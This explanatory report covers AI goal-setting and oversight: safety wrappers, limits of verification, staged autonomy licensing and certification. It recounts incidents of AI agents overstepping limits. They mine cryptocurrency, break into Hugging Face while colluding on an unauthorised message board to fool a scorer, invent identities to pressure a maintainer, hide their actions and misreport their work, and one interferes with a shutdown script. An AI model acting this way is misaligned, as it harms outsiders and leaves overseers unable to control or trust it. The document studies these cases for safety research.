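The US Air Force's F-16s have carried a system of this kind since 2014, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It has saved several pilots, including a student who passed out during a hard turn in 2016. This is good evidence that a backup can enforce a well-defined limit in a fast aircraft. But the terrain is fixed and mapped, so a crash is easier to predict than most of the harm that a system with a bad goal might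 cause.

Engineers can also formally verify the wrapper, which is often easier than verifying everything inside it. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) models a robot for inspecting nuclear sites. One controller proposes movements, a safety wrapper checks them against radiation rules, and another controller carries out the approved movements. *Safe-ROS* (2025) uses AJPF to check a small agent that serves as an inspection robot's safety function. In both designs, the part that needs a proof is much smaller than the whole robot.

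The Department of Defense warns that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. The wrapper that enforces the boundary also needs verification and testing, and the main software should not be able to interfere with it. In Palisade's shutdown test, o3 could interfere with the script meant to stop it, so the script wasn't a reliable backup.

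Run-time assurance can only enforce limits that the monitor can measure. It can keep the robot inside the field, for example, or cut power to the disarming tool until an approval code arrives. This would restrict what the robot could do in pursuit of a bad goal, even if nobody knew it had one. But measuring distance doesn't show whether the robot was right to start with the northern lane. If the robot stops clearing mines and maps the village from a permitted distance, the monitor won't intervene.

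### What no checker can decide

No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever adopt a forbidden goal. Suppose someone had such a checker. They could take any program P that has nothing to do with goals, and write a robot program that runs P and adopts the forbidden goal once P finishes. The checker's answer about the robot would show whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so the checker can't exist.

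Henry Rice extended this undecidability result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used a similar argument in "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" to conclude that nobody could write a program guaranteed to contain a superintelligence.

These results rule out a checker that works on every program, but engineers can choose which programs they build. If a program has a finite number of states, a checker can in principle examine all of them. AJPF relies on this assumption. A checker may also return "unknown", and an organisation can refuse to run any program that gets that result. The organisation would reject some harmless programs, but it could still have a proof for every program it used.

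In practice, the state-space explosion that mission testers also face is often a more serious obstacle. Simplifying the agent makes it easier to check but less able to tell situations apart. For example, an agent that records only "house nearby" can't treat an occupied house differently from a ruin.

Defining harm is a separate problem. Fisher and colleagues propose that if an agent believes a goal will eventually lead to something bad, it should never intend to pursue that goal. A checker can test this rule only after someone has defined "bad". "Within ten metres of a house" is easy to define, but harm can also come from leaving a path uncleared, or from destroying a crop that a family needs next winter. A rule that forbids every possible harm might leave the robot with no permitted option, because doing nothing can also cause harm.

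Even published rules can conflict. Among the aviation rules that Fisher and colleagues formalised, one requires an aircraft to turn right when another approaches head-on, and another requires it to make its turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise. An aircraft that meets another head-on near an aerodrome can't follow both rules as written. A human pilot would probably give priority to avoiding the collision, but someone has to write that priority into a program.

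### Guaranteed safe AI

In "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues more ambitiously propose high-assurance guarantees about what an AI system does to the world, which Fisher and colleagues chose not to verify. Their framework combines a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification*, which describes which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Others can check this proof, which may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

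The proposal doesn't require anyone to understand the whole AI system. A powerful model could design a simpler controller for the minefield robot, for example, and people could verify the controller. AI could also help write the world model and search for proofs. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a small, trusted program can check a finished one, so people wouldn't have to trust the AI that found it.

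The main objection is that the guarantee is only as good as the world model. Suppose a proof shows that the robot has at most a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone on each mission. The officer thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some important way, and that the risk would then be one in a thousand. The overall risk is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or about eleven in a million. If a better proof reduced the first risk to one in a billion, the total would still be about ten in a million. The officer would gain far more from checking the world model than from improving the proof.

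Dalrymple and colleagues expect world models to include uncertainty, which helps when the designers know what they are uncertain about, but less when they have left something out. A good model for a robot arm in a closed cell may need only the arm, the objects and some physics, while one for an assistant that advises millions of people would need to predict how those people will respond. Sifakis and Harel think autonomous systems are too complex for traditional model-based methods, and that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate a whole system. Their objection is even stronger for an assistant that can do almost anything on a computer.

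The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed the idea in 2024 with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Other researchers have made progress on some of the necessary tools. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a method that checks AI-written robot programs against safety specifications, then proves that combinations of the checked programs are also safe under stated assumptions. A system called the Safety Chip translates constraints written in ordinary language into temporal logic and blocks any proposed action that would violate them. It could be useful for language-model agents because it checks their actions without needing to read their goals.

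Translating instructions into logic remains a weak point. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that in one case study GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but whether those models captured the intended meaning remained unresolved. If a language model turns "stay away from occupied houses" into a formula about houses marked "occupied" on an old map, the verifier can prove that the robot follows the formula even as it drives up to a house where a family moved in last week.

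Guaranteed safe AI therefore seems most promising for narrow tasks in places engineers can describe well, such as inspecting a nuclear site within known radiation limits. It could also let people use an untrusted AI to design machines for such tasks. Nobody yet has a world model or definition of harm good enough to support the guarantee for a general-purpose agent that sets its own sub-goals on the open internet.

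## Incidents in which systems adopted goals nobody assigned

AI agents already work on the open internet without guarantees of that kind. In 2025 and 2026, some did things there that nobody had asked for and that their operators hadn't expected. Each may have adopted a new top-level goal, chosen a sub-goal that served its assigned task, or misunderstood its limits.

### Cryptocurrency mining during training

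A firewall at Alibaba Cloud flagged a burst of security violations from the company's own training servers. Researchers there were developing ROME, a language-model agent for software work such as fixing bugs. *Let It Flow* (2025), the preprint that describes ROME, reports that the team first suspected a misconfigured network or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training logs, they found that the violations coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and that the agent itself had started the actions that triggered them.

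In the most striking case, the agent opened a connection that gave an outside computer a way into the company's systems. The researchers also found that processors intended for training were mining cryptocurrency, which raised costs and exposed the company to legal trouble. Neither activity was mentioned in the agent's instructions or required by its tasks.

In the preprint, the researchers call these actions "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools. "Instrumental" suggests a sub-goal, but it is hard to see how mining cryptocurrency would help an agent fix a bug. Omohundro's argument about acquiring resources would predict that an agent seeks money because it is useful for many goals, but the researchers don't describe the agent trying to spend any. The mining may have had no purpose, and the agent may have reproduced a pattern from its training text, since attackers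 who break into cloud servers often install mining software.

If the agent did adopt mining as a goal, this would be the strongest form of goal-setting, like the minefield robot that abandons its field to map the village. This incident looks the most like a new top-level goal of those discussed here, but it also has the weakest evidence, because the researchers published none of the agent's reasoning.

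### The attack on Hugging Face

Far more evidence exists about the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of security tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag.

The most detailed account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning.

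The instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. But the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. One agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help where other agents could find it, although OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the board's discussion concerned them.

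In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. According to METR's investigation, however, the agents had already worked out the correct flags, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

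METR had a language model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning when they joined the attack during its busiest period for recruitment. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
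| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two figures are close, so the case for the scorer as the main motive depends more on a second classification. There, the scorer was the primary reason for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records were the primary reason for about 30%. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and its researchers didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. The earlier explanation therefore seems incomplete rather than wrong.

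Breaking into Hugging Face was a sub-goal. The agents were trying to get information about the scorer so they could fool it and get a passing score. OpenAI's technical report similarly describes the attack as a byproduct of trying to solve the evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Both descriptions can be right, because OpenAI wanted to measure how well the agents could exploit a particular weakness, and a faked pass would not have measured that.

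In the sample METR checked for this, no agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it". This is the second form of goal-setting, in which a system changes how much weight it gives a limit.

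The agents still observed some limits. One refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another continued with the attack but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea after a fourth vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people). But METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried.

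Some evidence suggests that the agents had a goal beyond their assigned tasks. They often shared discoveries that couldn't help them, and some risked failing their own tasks in experiments that would benefit only the others. Many of those who took this risk expected to lose little, because they thought the scorer would reject them anyway. One agent with a large budget left went ahead after reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero".

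Even so, helping a stranger pass a different test didn't serve the task OpenAI had assigned. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and working with other agents. These agents may have learned to help teammates and then treated everyone on the board as a teammate. That would be goal misgeneralisation, which seems more likely than the agents having formed a loyalty of their own.

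According to OpenAI, its agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the processes that handle its datasets), gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, while investigating an alert about activity on its own systems.

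### Fake identities in a security test

Eight days later, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. AISI had been asking agents to solve security challenges in simulated networks, such as finding a protected piece of data. It had given the agents internet access and switched off their safety filters to see what they could do at their best.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 that tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to appear harmless and considered starting again under another name. It also sent malicious files to real people.

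The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI investigated and found no real-world harm, although some of the actions had limited effects. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

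AISI concludes that the agent was trying to complete its assigned challenge, so getting the code accepted was a sub-goal. The limit is harder to classify than in the Hugging Face case. Nobody had told the agent not to use the internet this way or not to deceive people, because AISI hadn't thought models with alignment training needed such instructions. The agent therefore decided for itself on a limit that its instructions left open, much as the minefield robot does when nobody has mentioned the crops.

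It is also more plausible here that the agent misread the boundary. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led it to believe that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. AISI is also unsure when the agent realised that its targets were real. The agent's editing of its earlier activity doesn't prove that it knew it was doing wrong, because it would have had the same reason to hide what it had done if it thought it was playing an attacker in an exercise.

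### Bad instructions or implicit agency?

These incidents have an ordinary explanation: people set impossible tasks, wrote poor instructions and left internet access open. LawZero, a nonprofit developing an alternative design for AI, thinks there is a deeper cause. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* uses the term *implicit agency* for agent-like behaviour that emerges from a system without anyone designing it in.

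LawZero distinguishes implicit agency from explicit agency, in which designers put a model in a loop that prompts it to keep acting until a task is done. Anyone who looks at such a system can see why it keeps acting. Implicit agency comes from training. A model first learns to imitate human writing, much of which expresses goals. People generally don't want to die, for example, and LawZero connects this with models that resist shutdown. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve the model at particular tasks, which also trains it to plan towards goals as a coherent agent.

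LawZero applies this explanation to models that comply with new rules only to avoid repercussions, models that disable their oversight, and the models that blackmailed a fictional executive. Other researchers describe such behaviour as a failure to follow operators' values, or as a failure to give models a reliable sense of morality. LawZero doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

Poor instructions don't fully explain the behaviour. AISI found that clear instructions and a solvable task didn't always prevent it. In some runs, the agent overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended. The Hugging Face agents had clear instructions and knew they were breaking them. In AISI's later simulations with Astra, an explicit sentence about scope prevented most of the attacks but not all. Instructions evidently affect how often agents overstep, but something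 in the models must also explain why they respond to an obstacle this way.

That "something" needn't be implicit agency, though. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had plenty of explicit agency, including a score to reach and, in some cases, enough budget to run for days. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent. OpenAI adds that it trained this model while agents already had an unauthorised message board and internet access, so the model may have learned that these help. Developers could test this explanation by training a similar model without the board and giving it the same tasks.

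Implicit agency is much harder to test, because almost any unwanted behaviour could count as an example. LawZero acknowledges that the experiments it cites were partly contrived, and that Claude stopped blackmailing people when its instructions told it to put ethical principles first. That result doesn't refute LawZero, since an instruction that works in one scenario may fail in another. But it is in tension with the claim that training "deeply hardwires" these drives and that patches therefore aren't the answer. The claim also favours LawZero's own project to build an AI that estimates whether statements are true and never acquires such drives.

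The mining agent seems to be LawZero's best example, because mining served no task that anyone had set. LawZero presents it as evidence from "real deployments", but it happened during training, before the developers had finished shaping the agent's behaviour. For now, "autonomy over goals" is more useful as a name for what happened than as an explanation of it.

### What a case report can establish

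It is now clear that language model agents can deceive and attack real people and companies, even if some of the agents that did so believed they were in a simulation. One well-documented incident is enough to show that this can happen. Before July 2026, a sceptic could reasonably say that models behaved this way only in artificial stories.

The incidents also show that earlier checks had missed the danger. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for previous generations of models, and admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. OpenAI had several warnings. An agent left a note asking others for a missing file on 12 May, and an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access later that month. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, but advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI eventually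 concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

Case reports are much worse at showing how often something happens, because they usually leave out the uneventful runs. AISI's report is unusual in counting them. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
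| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and that agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, and one agent's decision could have contributed a good deal to the nine runs with violations. If the runs had been independent, Mythos 5's true violation rate in these conditions would probably be between about 11% and 35%. Even a precise rate would apply only to hard security challenges with the filters off.

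The share of agents that joined the Hugging Face attack depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 40,000, the 700 attackers were fewer than 2%. But METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of those joined in. Neither figure shows how likely an agent is to attack someone in general, since most agents never found the board, and those that did could see hundreds of others taking part. The Alibaba researchers don't report how many episodes involved misbehavior by their agent, so their case provides no rate.

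The incidents that people notice are also a biased sample. The mining agent triggered a firewall, OpenAI's agents overloaded an internal service and then broke into another company, and AISI's agent sent data through a channel that its security staff were watching. An agent that pursued an unassigned goal quietly, using only its permitted tools, might never have set off an alarm. If the minefield robot mapped the village in its spare hours and always returned to its lane before the next inspection, the inspectors would have no incident to report.

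Motives are even harder to establish. Most of the records that METR's team studied were too long for people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyze them. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. For example, when an agent submitted malicious code with an innocent-looking description, Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR couldn't rule out that Sol had lied in some of its analysis. At least 7% of the records also contained entries that the agents had falsified, though all the ones the team found were small experiments.

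Even an accurate record of an agent's reasoning wouldn't show where its goal came from. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations to cover whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Both questions were outside the scope METR had agreed with OpenAI, and METR acknowledges that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

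OpenAI has since published more reports of misaligned behaviour. The reference list of *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) includes two from September 2026 about agents communicating without authorisation, one of them through temporary file-hosting services. These reports suggest that the message board wasn't a unique event, but communication alone doesn't show what goal the agents had, since they could use it for almost any goal.

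To find out what goal the Hugging Face agents were pursuing, researchers would have to rerun the same model in the same situation, changing one thing at a time. They could give it solvable tasks, remove the message board, or tell it truthfully that nobody would check how it had obtained the flag. If it then submitted the flag and stopped, the attack had probably been only a means to a passing score. If it kept attacking Hugging Face, it must have had another goal. METR couldn't run these tests because OpenAI had deactivated the model and restricted access to it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it left the question open.

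## Granting goal-setting by stages, or withholding it

Researchers still can't say exactly why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but people have to decide how much freedom to give the next system. They can widen its authority gradually as it earns trust, or keep some decisions for themselves no matter how well it performs.

### The medical resident

Porter and colleagues propose the gradual approach for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate convincingly. For example, a robot that replaces a neurosurgeon would have to diagnose patients, plan operations and carry them out, and a mistake in any of these could kill someone. Brains also differ between patients, and a simulation that is wrong by a few millimetres is a poor substitute for testing in real surgery.

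Hospitals already give trainee doctors autonomy in stages. A new resident does low-risk work while an experienced doctor watches. The supervisor doesn't yet allow riskier procedures, but may ask the resident what they would do next if the decision were theirs. As the resident's answers and work improve, they do the simple tasks with less supervision and start on the risky ones with a supervisor present.

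For a machine, developers would build and train every capability at the start. Testers would then certify only the least risky capability that is still useful, and the armed forces would field the system for that job alone. While doing it, the system would record shadow decisions, meaning what it would have done in the riskier jobs. This differs from adding features one by one, because the riskier capability already exists and lacks only approval. Unlike a medical resident, the machine doesn't have to learn on the job, so developers can freeze its software and judge the shadow decisions.

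Porter and colleagues apply this to an autonomous fighter aircraft that can do several jobs. Testers might first certify it for reconnaissance only. On those flights, it would record when it would have made an electronic attack, such as jamming an enemy radar. If evaluators found these decisions sound, they could certify it for electronic attack, but at first a person would have to approve each engagement. Meanwhile, the aircraft would record what it would do with the next capability.

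### A ladder for the minefield robot

The aircraft example has no pass mark for each step. For the minefield robot, the stages and criteria might look like this:

| Stage | What the robot may do | What it only records | What it must show to move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mark suspected mines | Which lane it would clear | Testers' decision model predicts its lane in 95% of fields |
| 2 | Propose a lane, which an officer approves | When it would move within ten metres of a building | In 60 fields, no officer rejects a lane as dangerous, and experts accept its reasons |
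| 3 | Choose lanes itself inside a fixed boundary | Which mines it would disarm | 300 recalls obeyed, and 300 shadow decisions to disarm with none that experts judge unsafe |
| 4 | Disarm a mine after an officer approves that mine | Whether it would have gone ahead without approval | 3,000 such decisions with none that experts judge unsafe |
| 5 | Disarm mines without approval, far from houses | Decisions nearer to houses | No further stage |

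By the 3/n rule, 300 decisions without a failure would put the failure rate below about 1%, and 3,000 would put it below about 0.1%, if the decisions were independent. Lane choices need a different kind of criterion because nobody has an objective measure of a good lane, so the first two stages rely on a decision model and expert judgement.

The officer also needs a rule for moving the robot back down. For example, the robot might return to stage 2 if it ignores a single recall. If its software is frozen, the robot can't learn from a demotion, so it should stay at stage 2 until developers have changed the software and testers have checked the new version.

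No stage lets the robot change the ten-metre rule or choose its own mission. People can check its log to see how often it would have broken the rule, and a high count may be a good reason to withhold further autonomy. It is hard to see what criterion could justify letting the robot choose its own missions, since it would then also be choosing the standard of success.

The Department of Defense suggests plotting incorrect decisions, losses of control and other failures over time to predict when a system will be good enough. It warns that most statistical models for this don't account for changes in the environment. Moving a system up a stage is such a change, so a steady fall in a robot's errors at marking mines is little evidence of how quickly it will improve at disarming them.

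### What licensing takes for granted

When hospitals give a resident more authority, they rely on much more than the resident's recent work. They can assume ordinary aims, as the driving examiner does, and ordinary perception. A resident who recognises an artery in one patient will usually recognise it in the next, even in different light. But a robot that finds mines in dry grass may miss them in wet grass.

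Residents have also spent their lives handling fragile things and noticing when they hurt people, and they have been through medical school. An examination can be short and sample only a small part of their ability because the examiner already has good reason to think they have it. With a machine, the examiner may have little evidence beyond that sample.

The Department of Defense recommends comparing autonomous systems with proven standards for human operators, but admits that relevant standards may not exist. Even a good standard would leave out behavior that nobody worries about in people. For example, people who test human mine-clearers have no reason to check whether they would leave the minefield to map a village.

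A supervisor who leaves the room also depends on the resident to know when to call for help. Residents usually do, but the language-model agents in *Agents of Chaos* didn't reliably recognise when a situation was beyond them.

Machines have some advantages as candidates. They can take the same examination thousands of times, and once one has passed, a hospital can have as many copies as it wants. Porter and colleagues consider this one of the attractions of a robot surgeon. They also advise developers to release learning updates in batches, so that each machine doesn't develop its own weaknesses. But then all the machines share the same weaknesses, which is unlikely among a hundred residents.

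### What shadow decisions leave out

A shadow decision has no consequences, so testers never see the situations it would have led to. Suppose a mission takes twenty decisions. An officer makes each one while the robot records what it would have done, and 1% of its recorded decisions are wrong. That averages 0.2 wrong decisions per mission, but the robot made all its decisions in situations that a competent officer created.

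Once the robot acts for itself, its first mistake can take it somewhere that the log doesn't cover, such as a muddy lane with half its battery gone. In the worst case, every later decision is wrong as well. The chance that it has made a mistake by decision *t* is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, so the expected number of wrong decisions is

(1 − 0.99¹) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99²⁰) ≈ 2

This is ten times the estimate from the log. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved more generally in 2010 that when a program learns by imitating an expert, the extra errors it makes can grow with the square of the number of steps. In most missions errors probably build up more slowly, but the shadow log can't show how much more slowly. The problem is worse for goals than for single movements, because a sub-goal affects so many later decisions.

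One remedy is to let the robot carry out its decision in an exercise with dummy mines. Porter and colleagues describe a way for a machine to "pretend" if separate parts handle perception and goals. Testers can change the label that passes between the two parts, so that the machine treats a shipping container as a tank or a mannequin as a living person. The part that sets goals then receives the label "live mine" whether or not the mine is real. This should also help with evaluation awareness, at least if nothing else gives the exercise away. Most language-model agents don't separate perception from planning in this way, so they may detect that the mine is a dummy.

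OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides good evidence that supervised use can find failures that tests miss. It describes a model for long-running tasks that a limited group inside the company had been using. This use revealed kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole runs, and gave users a better view of the model and more control over it. Then it restored limited access. Apart from the pause, this is close to what the IDA recommends.

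OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the same day it linked the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents. Those agents were in an evaluation, which comes before the first stage of the ladder. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that the risks of developing and testing models inside the company also grow as models become more capable. A staged scheme therefore needs conditions for training and testing as well as release.

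### Writing down the argument

At each stage, somebody has to decide that the evidence is good enough and be able to explain why. Safety-critical industries have long used assurance cases for this, called safety cases when they concern safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It also says that the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI is still in its early days.

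The Department of Defense describes the usual method. A team states a claim, then divides it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to check. It explains how the evidence supports each one, and lists "defeaters", which are reasons the claim might be false. For stage 3, the main claim might be that the robot can safely choose its own lanes in a certain kind of field:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt |
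|---|---|---|
| It chooses only lanes inside the field | Proof about its written list of goals | The map may be out of date |
| It stays ten metres from buildings | Braking trials of the safety wrapper | All the trials were on dry ground |
| It obeys a recall | 300 runs without a failure | It may have recognised the tests |
| It chooses lanes for good reasons | Experts' review of 60 choices | The stated reasons may not be the real ones |

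The table clearly shows that the brakes should be tested on wet ground next, but it is less clear what to do about the last two doubts.

Suppose the team is 95% sure of each smaller claim. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, and it is at least 80% however the claims are related. That might be acceptable for a supervised trial in an empty field. But the 95% for the claim about the robot's reasons would be little more than a guess, and the Department of Defense warns that confidence is hard to calculate when a case depends on subjective judgement.

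A written safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the case had missed the key dangers, and that people had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years. A developer with a release date may be just as ready to assume that its model is safe.

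### Who issues the certificate

An outside examiner might help. Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates* in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. A certificate would state the highest of their five levels at which an agent may operate. The developer would give a third party, such as AISI or METR, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case" arguing that it behaves at that level and no higher. The third party would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or a different setting.

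It is difficult to show that an agent's autonomy is no higher than its certified level. Pittman pointed out that observing behaviour gives only a minimum level of autonomy, whereas a certificate has to give a maximum. An agent that consulted its user in every test could still stop doing so when it met an obstacle that nobody had tested.

The tests that Feng and colleagues suggest don't solve this. An agent would first attempt a set of tasks alone, and would count as level five if it reached the pass mark. If it failed, a helper would offer approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until it succeeded. This measures how much help an agent needs. Although the scheme is meant to separate autonomy from capability, a minefield robot with a bad camera would receive a lower autonomy level than one with a good camera, even if both were equally likely to ignore the officer.

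Feng and colleagues also worry that users at level four, whose main job is to approve consequential actions, will approve them without thinking, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this. In AISI's simulations, Astra asked for permission, received an automatic reply and often treated it as approval. Astra would have met the terms of a certificate that only required it to ask.

The Department of Defense recommends a narrower certificate, which covers particular tasks in limited operations. Testers withhold it for any task where the system hasn't proved trustworthy enough. This seems better suited to goal-setting, since an officer could certify the robot to choose lanes without certifying it to weigh a deadline against a safety rule. But somebody still has to invent realistic scenarios and judge the robot's choices, and the department concedes this judgement can be subjective.

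Whichever certificate people use, it will need frequent renewal. Porter and colleagues expect constant sensor upgrades, and a network tuned closely to one sensor may perform badly with another. The Department of Defense recommends isolating safety-critical code so that testers can quickly check minor changes elsewhere. Isolation doesn't help much when one neural network does everything, because retraining it to write better reports could also change how well it stays within its limits.

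A certificate for one machine also doesn't cover several working together. Porter and colleagues warn that the goals one system chooses can create situations that another never met in training. People now handle many such problems, but they will do less of this as machines deal directly with one another. The Hugging Face agents are an extreme example, because a test of one agent would not have shown what roughly 700 of them would do after finding a shared message board.

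### A test result that stopped a release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but decided not to after testing it. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September.

According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user, or tried to use outside tools and services when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes inaccurately reported what it had or hadn't done. In the IDA's terms, a model that decides for itself how far its permission extends is setting its own limits. If it also misreports its actions, its supervisor is less likely to notice.

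Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved by showing less "model laziness" (stopping before a task is finished), according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles. An agent that has learned to get through locked doors may treat a door somebody locked on purpose, which is a limit, the same way as a door it has merely lost the key to, which is an obstacle.

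The decision shows that testing whether a model stays within its limits can change what a company sells, even shortly before a planned launch. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The article also reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. These were not named, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to passing.

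Comparison with the previous version is also a weak criterion if that version was poor. GPT-6 Astra had attacked outsiders in many of AISI's simulated runs, so a successor could have improved on that and still overstepped often. The later GPT-6.2 Astra also left known obstacles out of its reports, which is close to one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1.

### US rules on autonomous weapons

The US military's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, also relies on review before use. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Department of Defense repeats this definition in its September 2025 guidebook. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it.

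The January 2023 version allows such weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt from review, including certain supervised defences against sudden attacks and systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

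Those exemptions partly explain the IDA's aircraft example. Electronic attack on equipment is a convenient second step because, as Porter and colleagues note, the directive permits it. If a person also selects each target, the aircraft is only semi-autonomous under the directive. An aircraft could therefore go through some of the steps before it needed a senior review.

The directive is mostly about who selects the target, and a system can have considerable executive autonomy without selecting targets. A planning program that decides which valley to search first, and so which villages the fighting reaches, is not an autonomous weapon if a soldier picks every target. A landmine sets no goals, but its victim triggers it without an operator, which is why the definition needs a separate exclusion for mines. The directive comes closer to regulating goals when it requires a weapon to complete its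 engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask for further instructions. The minefield robot could use the same rule.

The directive is a department policy, so the department can rewrite it without a new law. It also doesn't apply to OpenAI's agents or any other civilian system.

### The case for withholding

Granting autonomy in stages assumes that a system's behaviour at one stage helps predict its behaviour at the next. In "Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents" (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen and colleagues reject this assumption for long-term planning agents, which choose whichever plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind has a reason to prevent people from switching it off or withholding its reward.

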